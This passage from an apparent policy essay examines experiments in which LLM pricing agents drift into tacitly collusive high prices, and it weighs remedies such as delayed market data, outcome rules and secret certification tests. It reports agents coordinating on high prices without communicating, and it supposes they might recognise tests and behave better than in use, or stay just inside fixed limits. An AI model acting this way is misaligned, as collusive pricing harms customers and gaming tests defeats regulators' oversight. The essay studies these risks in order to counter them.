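| Five agents | 3% |

They conclude that collusion is fragile because real firms differ in many of these ways. This is a reasonable warning against treating the earlier results as forecasts, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. With GPT-5 mini, hiding one side's price history reduced the increase only from 57% to 42%. The percentages for larger markets also use the two-firm competitive price of $1.47 as their baseline. In Lee's four-firm market, which has the same unit cost and a similar design, the competitive price is $1.33. The four agents' average price of $1.63 is about 23% above that, not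 11%.

Another objection is that high prices may result from poor experimentation rather than strategy. An agent that never tries a lower price won't discover that it is more profitable. This probably explains some of Lee's results. In four of the 20 Gemini-only markets, every firm stayed at its opening price of $3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, an outcome that a cartel seeking profit would not choose. Better models may avoid such mistakes. The harm to customers is the same either way, but the difference would matter to a court looking for an agreement.

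Defenders of the experiments reply that real markets have features that make coordination easier, such as stable competitors and regular seasons. Riemer and colleagues randomly varied demand by up to 50%, and the profit gain stayed at about 0.46, compared with 0.44 without the variation.

The best evidence comes from research on German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which Lee cites. In places with only two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is what one would expect if the programs had learned to avoid competing with each other, although the software wasn't a language model. The simulations show that language models can produce the same result without communicating, but not how often they would do so for two distributors like A and B.

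### What companies and regulators could do

Rival firms could use different models, but Lee's results suggest that only some combinations of models would help. A also shouldn't ask which model B uses, because the answer could help A predict B's bids.

Regulators could delay or blur market data to make it harder for firms to notice and punish a price cut. In the bandage game, if a firm's price cut stays hidden for *L* weeks, the high price holds when

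*δ*ᴸ ≥ 0.5.

For a firm that discounts the future by about 10% a year, the delay would have to last more than six years. B would also notice a price cut much sooner, because its bandage sales would stop. In a real market, where sales rise and fall for many reasons, delay should help more, as the tests with a hidden price history suggest. But clinics also use published prices to find the cheapest supplier, so hiding prices from A and B could hurt the customers it was meant to protect.

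Rules could instead target outcomes, as the enforced rules in the Cournot market did, but applying them requires knowing what the outcome should have been. The researchers could calculate the competitive result because they had designed the market. Nobody knows exactly what A and B would charge for gloves under perfect competition, and a price may rise for an innocent reason, such as a factory closing. Agents may also learn to stay just inside a fixed limit. Outcome rules are therefore more practical for triggering investigations than for imposing automatic fines, except perhaps on a trading platform whose operator can see every sale and whose members have agreed to the rules.

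Human managers may lawfully follow a competitor's prices, so some people object that such rules would hold machines to a stricter standard. Riemer and colleagues answer that the law tolerates this practice in people because it is hard to sustain and hard to prove, and that it may not be hard for AI agents to sustain.

One proposal is to certify pricing agents before companies may use them. Testers would put an agent through simulated markets and judge it by its prices and profits, not its stated reasons. The agent would have to price competitively to pass, and it would fail if its profits were low because of bad decisions. The tests would stay secret and change often so that developers couldn't train for them. The certificate would cover a fixed set of instructions and lapse if the company changed them or trained the model further.

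Such testing would catch problems that no information barrier can, but it would be hard to run because companies replace models every few months and adjust instructions more often than that. An agent might also recognise a test and behave better than it does in use, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Regulators could start with markets that have few sellers and prices that are visible and change often, because the danger is greatest there.

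The tests would also need a wide range of opponents, because an agent's behaviour depends on who it faces. In Lee's markets, DeepSeek firms had a profit gain of only 0.24 when all four firms used DeepSeek, but 0.87 when two DeepSeek firms faced two Gemini firms. Testing DeepSeek only against itself would have missed most of the problem.
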